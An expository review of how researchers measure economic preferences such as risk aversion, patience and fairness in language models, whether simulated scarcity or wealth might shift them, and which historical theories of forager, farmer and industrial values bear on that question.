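# Economic preferences of language models, and whether simulated scarcity or wealth changes them

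## How economic preferences are measured in people and in language models

Economists study what people want mainly by looking at what they choose. In recent years, they and computer scientists have given the same choices to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one example, a model must choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation (roughly, the usual size of the swings around that average) of 10%. Portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Buchanan and Foster (2026) use this question to introduce *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a study in which twelve models chose from menus of the same form.

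Neither answer is wrong. A chooser who picks A gives up seven points of return to avoid ten points of deviation. A researcher learns little from one answer, but can lower B's return step by step until a chooser who liked B switches to A. The switching point shows how much extra return this chooser wants for bearing the extra risk. Economists call a trade-off inferred this way a revealed preference. When the prompt (the text that the model receives) does not specify what the model should want, the trade-off the model makes is its default preference.

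Inferring preferences from choices only works if the choices are consistent. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, if a person picks X when Y is also available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. If the same person elsewhere picks Y over X, with both still available, no single strict ranking fits both choices. People can have good reasons for choosing this way. The entry's example is a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, and a researcher who records only "apple" or "no apple" will wrongly conclude that her preferences are incoherent.

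Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind that causes choices or just a summary of those choices. On the first view, a machine may have no preferences, however regular its behaviour. Functionalists hold that a preference is whatever plays the right part in explaining behaviour, so a machine could have preferences. Researchers can measure preferences without settling this question, because the methods require only that choices be regular, which experiments can check.

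### Four kinds of task

In a lottery task, the participant chooses between a gamble and a sure sum of money. In an example from *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), the gamble offers a 50% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, and the sure sum rises row by row from $0 to $20. The gamble is worth $10 on average. Someone who takes the sure sum as soon as it reaches $8 is risk averse, because they accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for less uncertainty. Tasks that include possible losses also measure loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Economists express loss aversion as a number, lambda, which is 1 when losses and gains are weighed equally.

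Now-or-later tasks offer a choice between less money soon and more money later. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, had people split $500 between two payment dates four or eight weeks apart, with interest of up to 3% on the later part. Researchers can use such answers to work out a discount rate (k), which is how fast a payment loses value with delay, so a higher k means less patience.

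In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other has no say. The first player might choose either to keep 600 and give 400 or to keep 300 and give 700. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives the model the second player's role, where it has 0 points and its partner has 100. Players who give up money to avoid an unequal division show inequality aversion.

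In a work-for-pay task, the researcher describes a job and changes the pay offered until the subject accepts. The reservation wage is the lowest pay a subject will accept for work or inconvenience.

### Horton's proposal

In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed giving tasks like these to language models as stand-ins for people. He named the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. A theorist gives *Homo economicus* money, information and a goal, then works out what it would do. Horton suggested writing the same things into a prompt and recording the model's answer.

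*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), the current version of the paper, explains why models' answers might resemble human ones. Models' training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and how many hours to work. It also contains most published social science, so it includes theories about this behaviour as well as examples of it. Further training then makes models more likely to follow instructions and respond roughly as a person would.

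An economist's first objection is that text records what people say, and economists have long trusted actions more than words. Horton and colleagues reply that people online also reason openly about their real intentions and leave records of what they bought. This seems right but limited, and they concede that people are selective about what they post.

The paper's original results came from GPT-3 and are now in an appendix because they are badly out of date. Its purpose is still to learn about people. Much of the later work is about the models themselves, which is a different question even when the prompts look the same.

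### What changes when the subject is a model

A model does not simply return an answer. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random, with high scores more likely. A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. If only the letters A and B are in play, B's score exceeds A's by d, and the temperature is T, then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

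Suppose d is 1. The model answers B 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. The model ranks B above A at every temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe noisy human choice. Economists have to estimate a person's scores from behaviour, but they can read the scores of an open-weight model (one whose internal workings anyone can inspect) directly. With a closed model, they have to ask the question many times and count the answers.

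Studies differ in the temperature they use. Of twelve published studies that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, three set the temperature to 0, five set it to 1 and one set it to 0.7. Leaving the setting alone does not standardise it, because the defaults ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. At temperature 0, a model gives almost the same answer each time, but Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on models, warns that this setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

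Repeated sampling also creates a statistical problem. A thousand answers from one model to one prompt give a very precise picture of how that model responds to that prompt, but they are not independent in the way that answers from a thousand people are. Lin notes that researchers who treat them as independent participants get confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Fish and colleagues avoid this by counting each model as one subject. They put most questions ten times to each of 54 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and averaged the results. The effective sample size is still smaller than 54, because models from the same company tended to score alike.

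The 547 people in the same study had a 10% chance of a bonus that depended on their lottery choices. Models are not paid for their choices, although four of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed included a hypothetical payment rule in the prompt.

Small prizes can also hide differences between models. Fish and colleagues found that when the prize was $10, models often treated the question as arithmetic and picked the option with the higher expected value, so models that behave quite differently elsewhere looked identical. Differences appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more, which are too high for researchers to run the same task on people with real money.

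Finally, the model may have read about the experiment. Horton and colleagues say that a well-known set of dictator games is almost certainly in the training text of the models they tested, yet without an assigned role, those models chose quite differently from the original human participants. The models were therefore not reproducing the published result, but they could still recognise a textbook problem and give the textbook's answer. Their arithmetic on $10 lotteries looks rather like that. Researchers often guard against this by changing a question's wording or details. Horton and colleagues took a famous survey question about a shop raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, had GPT-4 rewrite it with other goods such as bread and sunscreen, and separately ran the original in ten other languages.

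### Default choices, acting and forecasting

A researcher can ask a model the portfolio question in three ways. Asking it with no added role measures the model's default preference. Adding a role prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person or agent such as a cautious retiree, measures how the model plays that role. Asking what share of retirees would pick A measures the model's beliefs about people. A model could choose B for itself, choose A as the retiree and forecast that 70% of retirees choose A, all without contradicting itself.

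Role prompts are very common in this literature. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes prompts that tell the model to behave like a described personality and then list the gambles. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) says that researchers usually give the model a description of a person or group, then a scenario, then a questionnaire. The paper disputes that this simulates human psychology, but grants that the models' answers have matched people's in a variety of experiments.

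*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes, while an interaction effect is a difference in how much the treatment matters, for instance between rich and poor people. The interaction figure is therefore the relevant one for using a model to learn how wealth changes people's responses to a treatment.

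A model's ability to play an assigned role is also weak evidence about its default preferences. When Horton and colleagues told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek to care only about fairness, or only about their own payoff, the models mostly did so, which shows that they follow instructions.

A model's default preferences are not always easy to distinguish from its performance of a character. The surveys that Fish and colleagues used were written for humans, and the prompt asked each model to answer from its own preferences as if it were in the situation described. When asked about taking a skydiving class, GPT 5.6 Terra replied that it had no personal preferences and then rated its likelihood at 3 out of 7. That 3 could be a default preference or a performance of a hypothetical cautious human. One way to find out is to test whether the score predicts anything else the model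 does.

### Preferences and constraints

A worker may take extra shifts in the week her rent is due because she needs the money, even if she enjoys work no more than before. If someone gave her the rent money, she might well drop the shifts. Economists call this an income effect, a change in someone's choices that comes from having more or less money while their preferences stay the same.

People may prefer money now because they are impatient or because they are short of cash. Carvalho and colleagues surveyed 3,821 Americans from households with incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning them to answer shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday leaned more towards money now. Some participants also chose between a short survey soon and a longer one a month later, and the two groups made similar choices. General impatience should have led the before-payday group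 to put off the work more often, even at the cost of doing more of it, whereas a shortage of cash would affect only choices about money. The groups also took similar risks. The researchers conclude that a lack of ready money explains the difference. However, the shortage was brief and everybody knew when it would end, so the study does not show what lasting poverty does.

A model has no rent to pay, so if it takes the earlier payment when told that rent is due, it may only have worked out what a person in that position ought to do. The same problem affects every test of simulated scarcity or abundance, in which prompts or simulated environments describe resources as short or plentiful. The payday study suggests a check, which is to include a choice that the described shortage gives no reason to change. If that choice also changes, altered preferences become a more plausible explanation, although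 the model may still be acting out a stereotype of the poor.

### What would count as a stable trait

A stable trait should produce the same ranking of options across sessions, wordings and tasks. Consistency across sessions is the easiest to test. Psychologists give the same questionnaire twice and correlate the scores; Lin reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for one well-tested personality inventory. With a model, the second session has to start from an empty conversation, because a model tends to repeat the pattern of any earlier answers in the conversation. The company may also have updated the model between sessions without changing its name.

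Researchers can change a choice's frame (its wording, order or viewpoint) while keeping the choice itself the same. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) keeps every payoff fixed and varies details such as whether a player is called "Employee 47" or "Player A". It fits a rule that predicts a model's choices in some frames, then compares how well that rule and a rule fitted directly to a new frame predict choices in the new frame. Across seven economic tasks, the transferred rule often did worse. Most of the models tested were small, and all are now old (GPT-4.1-nano, two Llama 3.1 models, Gemma-3-12B and DeepSeek-R1). The rule transferred better for DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

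Buchanan and Foster found that people's rankings of portfolios stayed fairly steady, but the strength of a preference could shift when they added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already offered. A test that requires preferences to have the same strength in every context, and not just the same ranking, would probably be too strict.

A model can make perfectly consistent choices in each of two roles and still have different preferences in them, so consistency within one session is limited evidence of stable preferences. Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds with changing exchange rates, and scored how well one set of preferences could explain all the choices. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.000 on the risk version, compared with averages of 0.881 to 0.980 in human studies. Assigning personas did not change such scores, but it significantly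 shifted the models' preferences in a separate set of games.

Agreement across tasks is the hardest requirement for measures of preferences to meet. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured preferences with fifteen standard instruments and found that the results did not consistently predict play in three games about shared resources and joint contributions. However, rules fitted to play in one game had some predictive value in the others.

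Fish and colleagues ran a similar test on advice. They dropped 25 of their 54 models for answers that were too incompetent or erratic to interpret. Among the other 29, survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was on dilemmas that real people had written. Five newer models, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, loosely fitted this pattern. These results are some reason to take survey answers such as the 3 for skydiving seriously. Lottery scores did not predict the models' advice, and the human participants' own lottery scores did not predict which advice they preferred.

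## What theories of forager, farmer and industrial values predict about wealth and scarcity

The payday study suggests that a shortage of cash can change people's choices while their preferences stay the same. Some scholars go further and argue that, given enough time, wealth and poverty change what people want. The historian Ian Morris and the economist Robin Hanson each have an era-based theory, in which the way a society makes its living (foraging, farming or industry) shapes its values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart has a closely related theory about growing up secure. All three think that people in rich industrial societies care more about equality or free expression than their farming ancestors did. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about how quickly a person's values would change if they became rich or poor.

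### Morris: values that suit a way of getting energy

In 1982 Morris was a student on an archaeological dig in the Greek farming village of Assiros. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When another student asked why she wasn't riding, the man said that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris tries to explain that answer and his own surprise at it.

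Morris's explanation, which he sets out in a 2022 80,000 Hours interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, starts with energy. Foragers follow wild plants and animals, so they mostly live in small groups that keep moving. Groups that treat their members as equals do better than those that don't, and in time people come to see equality as right. Farming yields more food but needs irrigation, roads and a lot of labour, which hierarchical societies proved better at organising. Landowners whose harvests left too little surplus to pay wages forced people to work, and farming peoples came to see slavery as natural. After the Industrial Revolution, societies that let women and excluded minorities work and own property had the advantage.

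Morris says that foragers take fairness to mean treating everybody the same, whereas farmers take it to mean recognising that people differ. An Egyptian farmer who gave the Pharaoh most of the grain could think the division fair, so a player who splits money unequally in a game may still care about fairness.

In *The Lunch Question* (2015), Morris gives figures for income and inequality in the three eras. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). Foragers lived on the equivalent of about $1.10 a day in 1990 dollars, with a Gini coefficient of around 0.25. Farmers had $1.50 to $2.20 a day and a coefficient of around 0.45. The world average income has since reached about $25 a day, and in the rich countries of the OECD the coefficient after tax was 0.26 in 1970 and 0.31 in 2012. These figures are only indirect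 evidence of how people felt about inequality, but they show that equality doesn't simply rise with income, since the poorest societies were about as equal as the richest. Morris's theory therefore predicts very little about the effect of a prompt that says "you are poor" without saying whether the person is a forager or a farmer.

Morris compares only attitudes to equality, hierarchy and violence, so the book doesn't test his argument on risk, patience or leisure. He suspects that most other values would show similar patterns, and says that critics could use any that don't to falsify his argument.

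Economists have doubts about the causal claim. Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, reduces the theory to the claim that the mode of production determines institutions, which determine values. Morris's statistical test compares present-day countries on how much of their economy lies outside farming and how secular their values are. Bisin finds the evidence rich but unconvincing about causation. He adds that in standard models of social norms, the same circumstances can support several norms, and a population may settle on any of them. Morris accepts some of this variation, and describes Athens and Sparta as having very different gender relations and politics although both lived by farming. His theory is better read as a claim about the average of many societies than as a prediction about any particular farmer.

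### Hanson: rich people drift back to forager habits

Hanson has developed his version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. *Two Types of People* (2010) contrasts foragers with farmers. Foragers love travel and exploration, work fewer hours, spend more time on music and stories, dislike inequality and push for sharing. Farmers work longer at duller jobs, have more self-control, prepare for war and famine, and accept hierarchy. Hanson thinks it is no coincidence that foragers, so described, resemble modern liberals and farmers resemble conservatives.

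In his account, forager ways come naturally to people, and farming required them to behave unnaturally. He argues in *Fear Made Farmers* (2010) that farming societies enforced this behaviour with moralising gods and the threat of ostracism. Such threats work best on poor people, for whom exclusion could mean death. As industry made people richer, the fear weakened and they returned to forager ways. School and the workplace are exceptions, because industry needs their ranking and discipline to produce wealth.

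Some of the evidence for this mechanism now looks weaker. Hanson relied on a literature of more than 175 experiments in which reminders of death made people defend their culture's norms more strongly. Many Labs 4, a later replication across many laboratories, did not reproduce a classic result from that literature. Fear might still enforce norms among people in real danger, which laboratory reminders of death hardly test.

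In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a review of Morris's book, Hanson accepts that competition between groups explains forager and farmer values. Both foragers and farmers were extremely poor, so a small advantage could let one group replace another, and this went on for hundreds or thousands of generations. Industrial society has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people in it are too rich for a shortage of goods to eliminate them. Surveys also show individuals changing their values within their lifetimes, without more successful nations replacing others. Hanson concludes that human values are conditional on wealth, and that the tendency to respond to being rich existed long before anyone was rich.

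Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, raised a similar doubt with Morris, suggesting that competition now puts much less pressure on values. Morris flatly disagreed. Yet when Wiblin proposed that wealth gives people time to reflect and lets them act on their ideals, Morris called it the same theory as his own. He said that more energy was the ultimate cause in both, and that nobody yet knew the mechanism. The mechanism matters a great deal for an experiment on individuals. If values change only because some groups outcompete others, a poor farmer who wins a fortune can keep all his values, whereas on Hanson's account he should start to hold them less strictly.

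By the same logic, a return to poverty could bring back farmer values. In *The Age of Em* (2016) and in several posts, Hanson imagines a future economy of ems, software copies of particular human brains. He expects their wages to fall to subsistence, and *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010) suggests that farmer-style stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control might then serve better than forager habits. Low incomes would also make fear a strong influence again. But Hanson expects fierce competition among ems as well as poverty, so if ems did turn out dutiful and hard-working, we couldn't tell which of the two was the cause.

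Poverty alone does not produce farmer values, since foragers were at least as poor as farmers but held forager values. In Hanson's theory, poverty makes people responsive to farming norms that are already present. The text that language models learn from certainly contains those norms, which is some reason to expect a model told that it is poor to express farmer values.

To test his theory in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, then to score each change as towards forager style, towards farmer style or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89% in the last century went towards forager style, against 59% and 65% in the two centuries before and 37% between 1400 and 1726. The pattern fits his theory, but the models chose the changes as well as scoring them, and they may have been trained on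 his posts, which have been online since 2010. Scores from independent historians, using a list that somebody else had drawn up, would be much more convincing.

### Inglehart: what matters is growing up secure

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) restates Inglehart's theory, which is based on surveys, as two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs, so they care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression once they have enough food and safety. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect conditions before they reached adulthood and change little afterwards. A society's values therefore lag behind its wealth by 15 or 20 years, the time it takes for children raised in prosperity to grow up.

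Researchers measured this by asking people to choose between goals. Those who picked goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order counted as materialists, and those who picked goals such as free speech and more say in government counted as post-materialists. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people over 65, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among 18- to 25-year-olds.

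Inglehart followed the age groups until 2006 and found that the young did not become more materialist as they aged. Recessions and inflation made every group more materialist for a while, but this effect faded and the gaps between the groups largely remained. This is strong evidence of lasting differences between generations, but weaker evidence that childhood security caused them, because the younger generations had also spent longer in school.

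Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, tried to separate these explanations using surveys of individuals in eight West European countries from 1973 to 1984. They found no significant effect of economic conditions when respondents were growing up. Education and economic conditions at the time of the survey explained far more. They also pointed to surprisingly high post-materialism in surveys of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, despite poor economies. Inglehart replied that communism had provided secure jobs, low rents and free medical care. Duch and Taylor objected that a theory is very hard to refute if its defenders can find security in both rich and poor countries.

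The questionnaire is another weak point. Duch and Taylor cite Dutch data in which the same people's answers changed considerably over five years. They also cite an analysis by Clarke and Dutt in which post-materialism rose with unemployment, although Inglehart's theory predicts that insecurity should lower it. "Fighting rising prices" was one of the options, so the measure partly tracked worries about inflation. Neither Inglehart nor Duch and Taylor measured patience or attitudes to risk, so applying his theory to economic games goes beyond what he tested in these surveys.

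### What people do in games and at work

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the best-known economic experiments across different ways of life, which were run in 15 small-scale societies. In the ultimatum game, average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in Peru, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. If foraging made people share in the way that Morris and Hanson describe, the foraging groups should have been near the top. The Aché, who forage in Paraguay, offered 51% on average, but the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, offered 40% in one large camp and only 27% in smaller ones.

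Offers were higher in groups where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more from working together, as whaling crews do. These two features explained much of the difference between groups. Individual differences in wealth did not explain how people played. A follow-up, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), by Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, again linked fairness towards strangers to markets, and also to membership of a world religion.

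The game may be a poor test of the idea of the generous forager, even though the results appear to contradict it. In an Evonomics article for a general audience, the researchers say that anonymous games with cash prompt people to follow market norms, whereas life in small societies depends on kinship, reciprocity and status. Someone who keeps the money may be favouring his family over a stranger he will never identify. A Hadza hunter can share meat in camp every week and still make a low offer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a general preference for equal splits than against the sharing that anthropologists have seen. The same caution applies to results from models acting as members of such societies.

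Working hours appear to give the era theories better support. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos reported in 2018 that adults in low-income countries work about 50% more hours a week than adults in high-income countries. The difference holds for men and women and at all levels of education. Hanson would expect this if richer people use their wealth to have as much leisure as foragers, but a plain income effect would produce the same difference. Within the richest countries, though, people on higher wages work at least as much as those on lower wages. Higher wages let people afford more time off but also increase the pay they lose by taking it, so wage differences are a poor test of what wealth alone does.

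The usual starting point for risk and patience is *On the Psychology of Poverty*, a 2014 review by Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr. They argued that poverty causes stress and low mood, which make people more short-sighted and less willing to take risks, and that the resulting choices can keep them poor. The payday study found evidence only of short-sightedness, and only in choices about money.

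Experiments that make people feel or imagine scarcity are the closest human counterpart to giving a language model a prompt about poverty. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 such studies in a 2021 paper. Some effects replicated strongly, while others did not replicate at all.

Nicolas Baumard argues that affluence changes preferences themselves. In *Psychological Origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2019), he starts from evidence that England was unusually well off before it industrialised. He then draws on life history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology about how organisms adjust to safe or harsh surroundings. According to this theory, exploring and planning for the distant future are more worthwhile where resources are plentiful and early death is rare. Baumard proposes that comfortable English people became more patient and optimistic for this reason, and so more inventive.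 He therefore puts affluence before industry, whereas Morris argues that industry brought the new values. Researchers can't use lotteries to test the preferences of people who lived in the 18th century. A family with savings could also afford years of tinkering without any change in its preferences, so the historical record doesn't easily separate Baumard's explanation from an income effect.

### The predictions side by side

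An income effect can look remarkably like a change in preferences. Suppose someone values money logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth always feels equally good. They consider a coin toss that pays $60 or costs $50. Such a person accepts when

(1 + 60/W) × (1 − 50/W) > 1

where W is their wealth. With $100 the product is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so they refuse. With $10,000 it is 1.006 × 0.995, just above 1, so they accept. Their attitude to money is identical in both cases. Inglehart himself compares his scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, the principle at work here, so that half of his theory is close to an income effect. The socialisation hypothesis is what makes it a theory of changed values.

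Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now or expected to have. They tend to be cautious about likely gains but will gamble to escape a likely loss. Someone who has just lost half their savings may therefore take a risk they would have refused the week before. A person who has always been poor has suffered no recent loss, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect them to gamble.

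In the table, the first sign in each cell is for abundance and the second for scarcity. A plus means more risk-taking, patience, sharing or leisure, and a minus means less. Brackets mark predictions that follow from the theory's general claims, though its author did not apply those claims to choices of this kind. A question mark means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Theory | Risk-taking | Patience | Sharing | Leisure |
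|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | (+ / −) | (− / +) | + / − | + / − |
| Morris | ? | ? | depends on way of life: foragers +, farmers −, industry + | ? |
| Inglehart | (+ / −) | ? | ? | (+ / −) |
| Baumard | (+ / −) | + / − | ? | ? |
| Income effect | + / − | + / − if cash is short for a time | + / − | + / − |
| Prospect theory | ? / + after a loss | ? | ? | ? |
| Psychology of poverty | + / − | + / − | ? | ? |

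The theories conflict most sharply over patience. Hanson describes farmers as having more self-control than foragers, and in a post quoted in Isegoria's *Self-Control is Culture-Control* (2010), he cites a book that credits farming with less laziness and more deferred gratification. If scarcity makes people act more like farmers, it should make them more willing to wait. Haushofer and Fehr, as well as Baumard, expect scarcity to make people less patient. The income effect alone would also make someone who needs cash this week less willing to wait.

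Hanson has a possible answer, since that post suggests that what people call self-control is really control by their culture. A hungry farmer who doesn't eat the seed corn may be obeying a rule and still have a high discount rate. On this reading, scarcity would make people more willing to wait only where a norm demands it, such as when saving for a daughter's wedding. It would not do so for a choice between $50 now and $60 next month, where no norm applies. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to disprove. An experiment could include both kinds of choice.

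Prospect theory's prediction about risk differs from those of the other theories only when the scarcity is a loss. "You have lost your savings" and "you have never had savings" can describe the same bank balance, but a researcher who treats them as the same condition may miss two real effects because they cancel out. The leisure column is the least useful for telling the theories apart, because every theory that makes a prediction about leisure makes the same one. A model that works less when told it is rich would therefore support all of those theories.

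Poor foragers help separate the effect of values on sharing from the effect of income. Morris and Hanson both expect them to favour equal division, whereas an income effect would give them a reason to keep more. A rich landlord in a farming society is the opposite case, since he can easily afford to share but people in his culture see no need to.

### Prompts as circumstances, training as upbringing

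Researchers can expose a model to scarcity by describing it in a prompt or by training the model on material in which resources are short. Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis suggests that the two methods could have very different effects. A prompt resembles a person's present circumstances, because it comes after training and its influence ends with the conversation. Training is more like upbringing, because it sets the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

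If the comparison holds and Inglehart is right, a prompt about poverty should act like a recession, changing the model's answers for a time but not its default preferences. Changing those would take training. If Duch and Taylor are right, current conditions matter more than early ones, so a prompt might produce most of the effect. But education was their other strong predictor, and its natural counterpart is also training. Hanson's view is somewhere in between. He thinks adults change as they grow richer, but through years of feeling safe, and a sentence about overdue rent poses no threat to a model.

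Inglehart found that Europeans returned to their earlier values after a recession. Because their values could have changed permanently, this was evidence that the earlier ones were deep-seated. A similar recovery in a model would not be, since a model with fixed weights and no memory of past conversations always returns to its default preferences in a new conversation. Inglehart's comparison of generations, which found that the gap between older and younger Europeans survived the recession, applies better to models. Researchers could give models with different training the same description of poverty and see whether the gap between their preferences also survives.

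The idea of upbringing applies only loosely to a language model, because its training text comes from many eras. That text includes Aristotle on slavery, ethnographies of foragers and an enormous amount written by people in rich industrial countries. Most subsistence farmers in history left no writing, so much of what a model learns about their lives comes from people who were better off. Companies then use alignment training to make the model helpful, harmless and honest, which shapes its answers more deliberately than any community shapes a child's values. If a poverty prompt fails to change a model's default preferences, the result is what Inglehart would expect, and only an experiment that changed the training could count against his theory.

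## The case that models have stable risk preferences set by training

Several research groups have measured a model's attitude to risk before and after changing its training, and others have measured models as companies release them. Their results support the view that the trade-off between risk and return that a model's fixed weights produce is a preference in the economist's sense, which training created and further training can change. Buchanan and Foster make this argument most precisely.

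### Why a model's scores can stand in for utilities

The formula given earlier for choosing between A and B extends to any number of tokens. If token i has score u_i and the temperature is T, the model picks it with probability

P(i) = e^(u_i/T) / Σ e^(u_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Economists arrive at the same formula by another route. They suppose that each option has a fixed utility, that a random shock pushes each utility up or down, and that the person takes whichever option comes out highest:

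U_i = u_i + T × ε_i

Buchanan and Foster prove that the two descriptions match exactly when the shocks ε are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. They fix the shock to option i and calculate the probability that i beats each rival j, which happens when j's shock is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/T. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that i beats every rival is the product of these probabilities. Averaging that product over the distribution of ε_i gives the first formula. The model's scores take the place of utilities, and the temperature sets the amount of noise.

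The proof is sound, but it applies to anything a model writes. A model completing "Mary had a little" also has scores, but they don't show that it prefers lambs. Scores should be called utilities only if a portfolio's score stays roughly the same when the prompt changes and when the portfolio is compared with a different alternative. The experiments test whether it does.

To turn scores into an attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of x is worth x − βx². The expected value of a portfolio is then

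V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. R is the average squared return, and β is the price the chooser puts on it. A positive β means risk aversion, and at zero only the expected return matters.

Suppose portfolio A has a return of 6% and a deviation of 10%, while B has a return of 10% and a deviation of 30%. R is 36 + 100 = 136 for A and 100 + 900 = 1,000 for B. B's return is 4 points higher and its R is 864 higher, so the two portfolios have equal value when β is 4/864, or about 0.0046. For a model with a β of 0.003, such as Qwen 3 (8B), A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 7.0, so the model prefers B. GPT-4o has a β of 0.007, which makes A worth 5.0 and B worth 3.0, so it prefers A.

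How often a model acts on its preference depends on a second number, κ, which converts differences in V into differences in scores. At a temperature of 1, the published estimates imply that GPT-4o would choose A roughly two times in three, and Qwen 3 (14B) roughly one time in three. Llama 3.1 (8B) has a higher β than GPT-4o, meaning it is more risk averse by this measure, but its κ is so small that it would choose A only 54% of the time and take the gamble otherwise.

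In June 2026, the researchers tested the twelve models, seven open-weight and five closed, without letting them reason before answering. The menus came from 170 portfolios with returns of 2% to 18% and deviations of 10% to 55%. The researchers showed each menu twice with the positions swapped, so they could subtract any bias towards the first option.

All twelve models were risk averse. Their β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). The two Claude models tested, 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet, had values of about 0.004 and 0.005. When the researchers tested the open-weight models on a new, randomly drawn set of menus, β barely changed, but the formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation in scores, down from 89% to 98%. The formula describes these models' behavior fairly well, but it is clearly not the rule they follow.

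### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Test | What it checks | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers A or B and nothing else | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal shares | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Dominance (monotonicity) | A portfolio with more return and less risk wins | 1.000 for all |
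| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the choice passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds of A against B unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect scores on dominance and continuity are limited evidence of coherent preferences, because both tests are easy to pass. A model can pass the dominance test by comparing two pairs of numbers, without weighing risk against return. The continuity test only uses paths that start below a reference portfolio and end above it in the model's own ranking, so a crossing somewhere in between is almost guaranteed. The transitivity test is more informative because it compares answers to separate prompts. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, and the other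 eleven models scored above 0.95.

The very poor reflexivity scores are harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. The failure starts to matter when the portfolios are close but not identical. The open-weight models never chose by position in the 1,260 pairs of menus where one portfolio dominated the other. They did so in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off and in 42% of pairs the researchers had built to be equally attractive.

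The last test weakens the case for stable preferences the most. It adds a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two, A and B, so no one should choose it, and adding it should not change the choice between A and B. Llama 3.1 (8B) came close to this, with a score of 0.920, which corresponds to the odds of A against B shifting by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 (31B) scored 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

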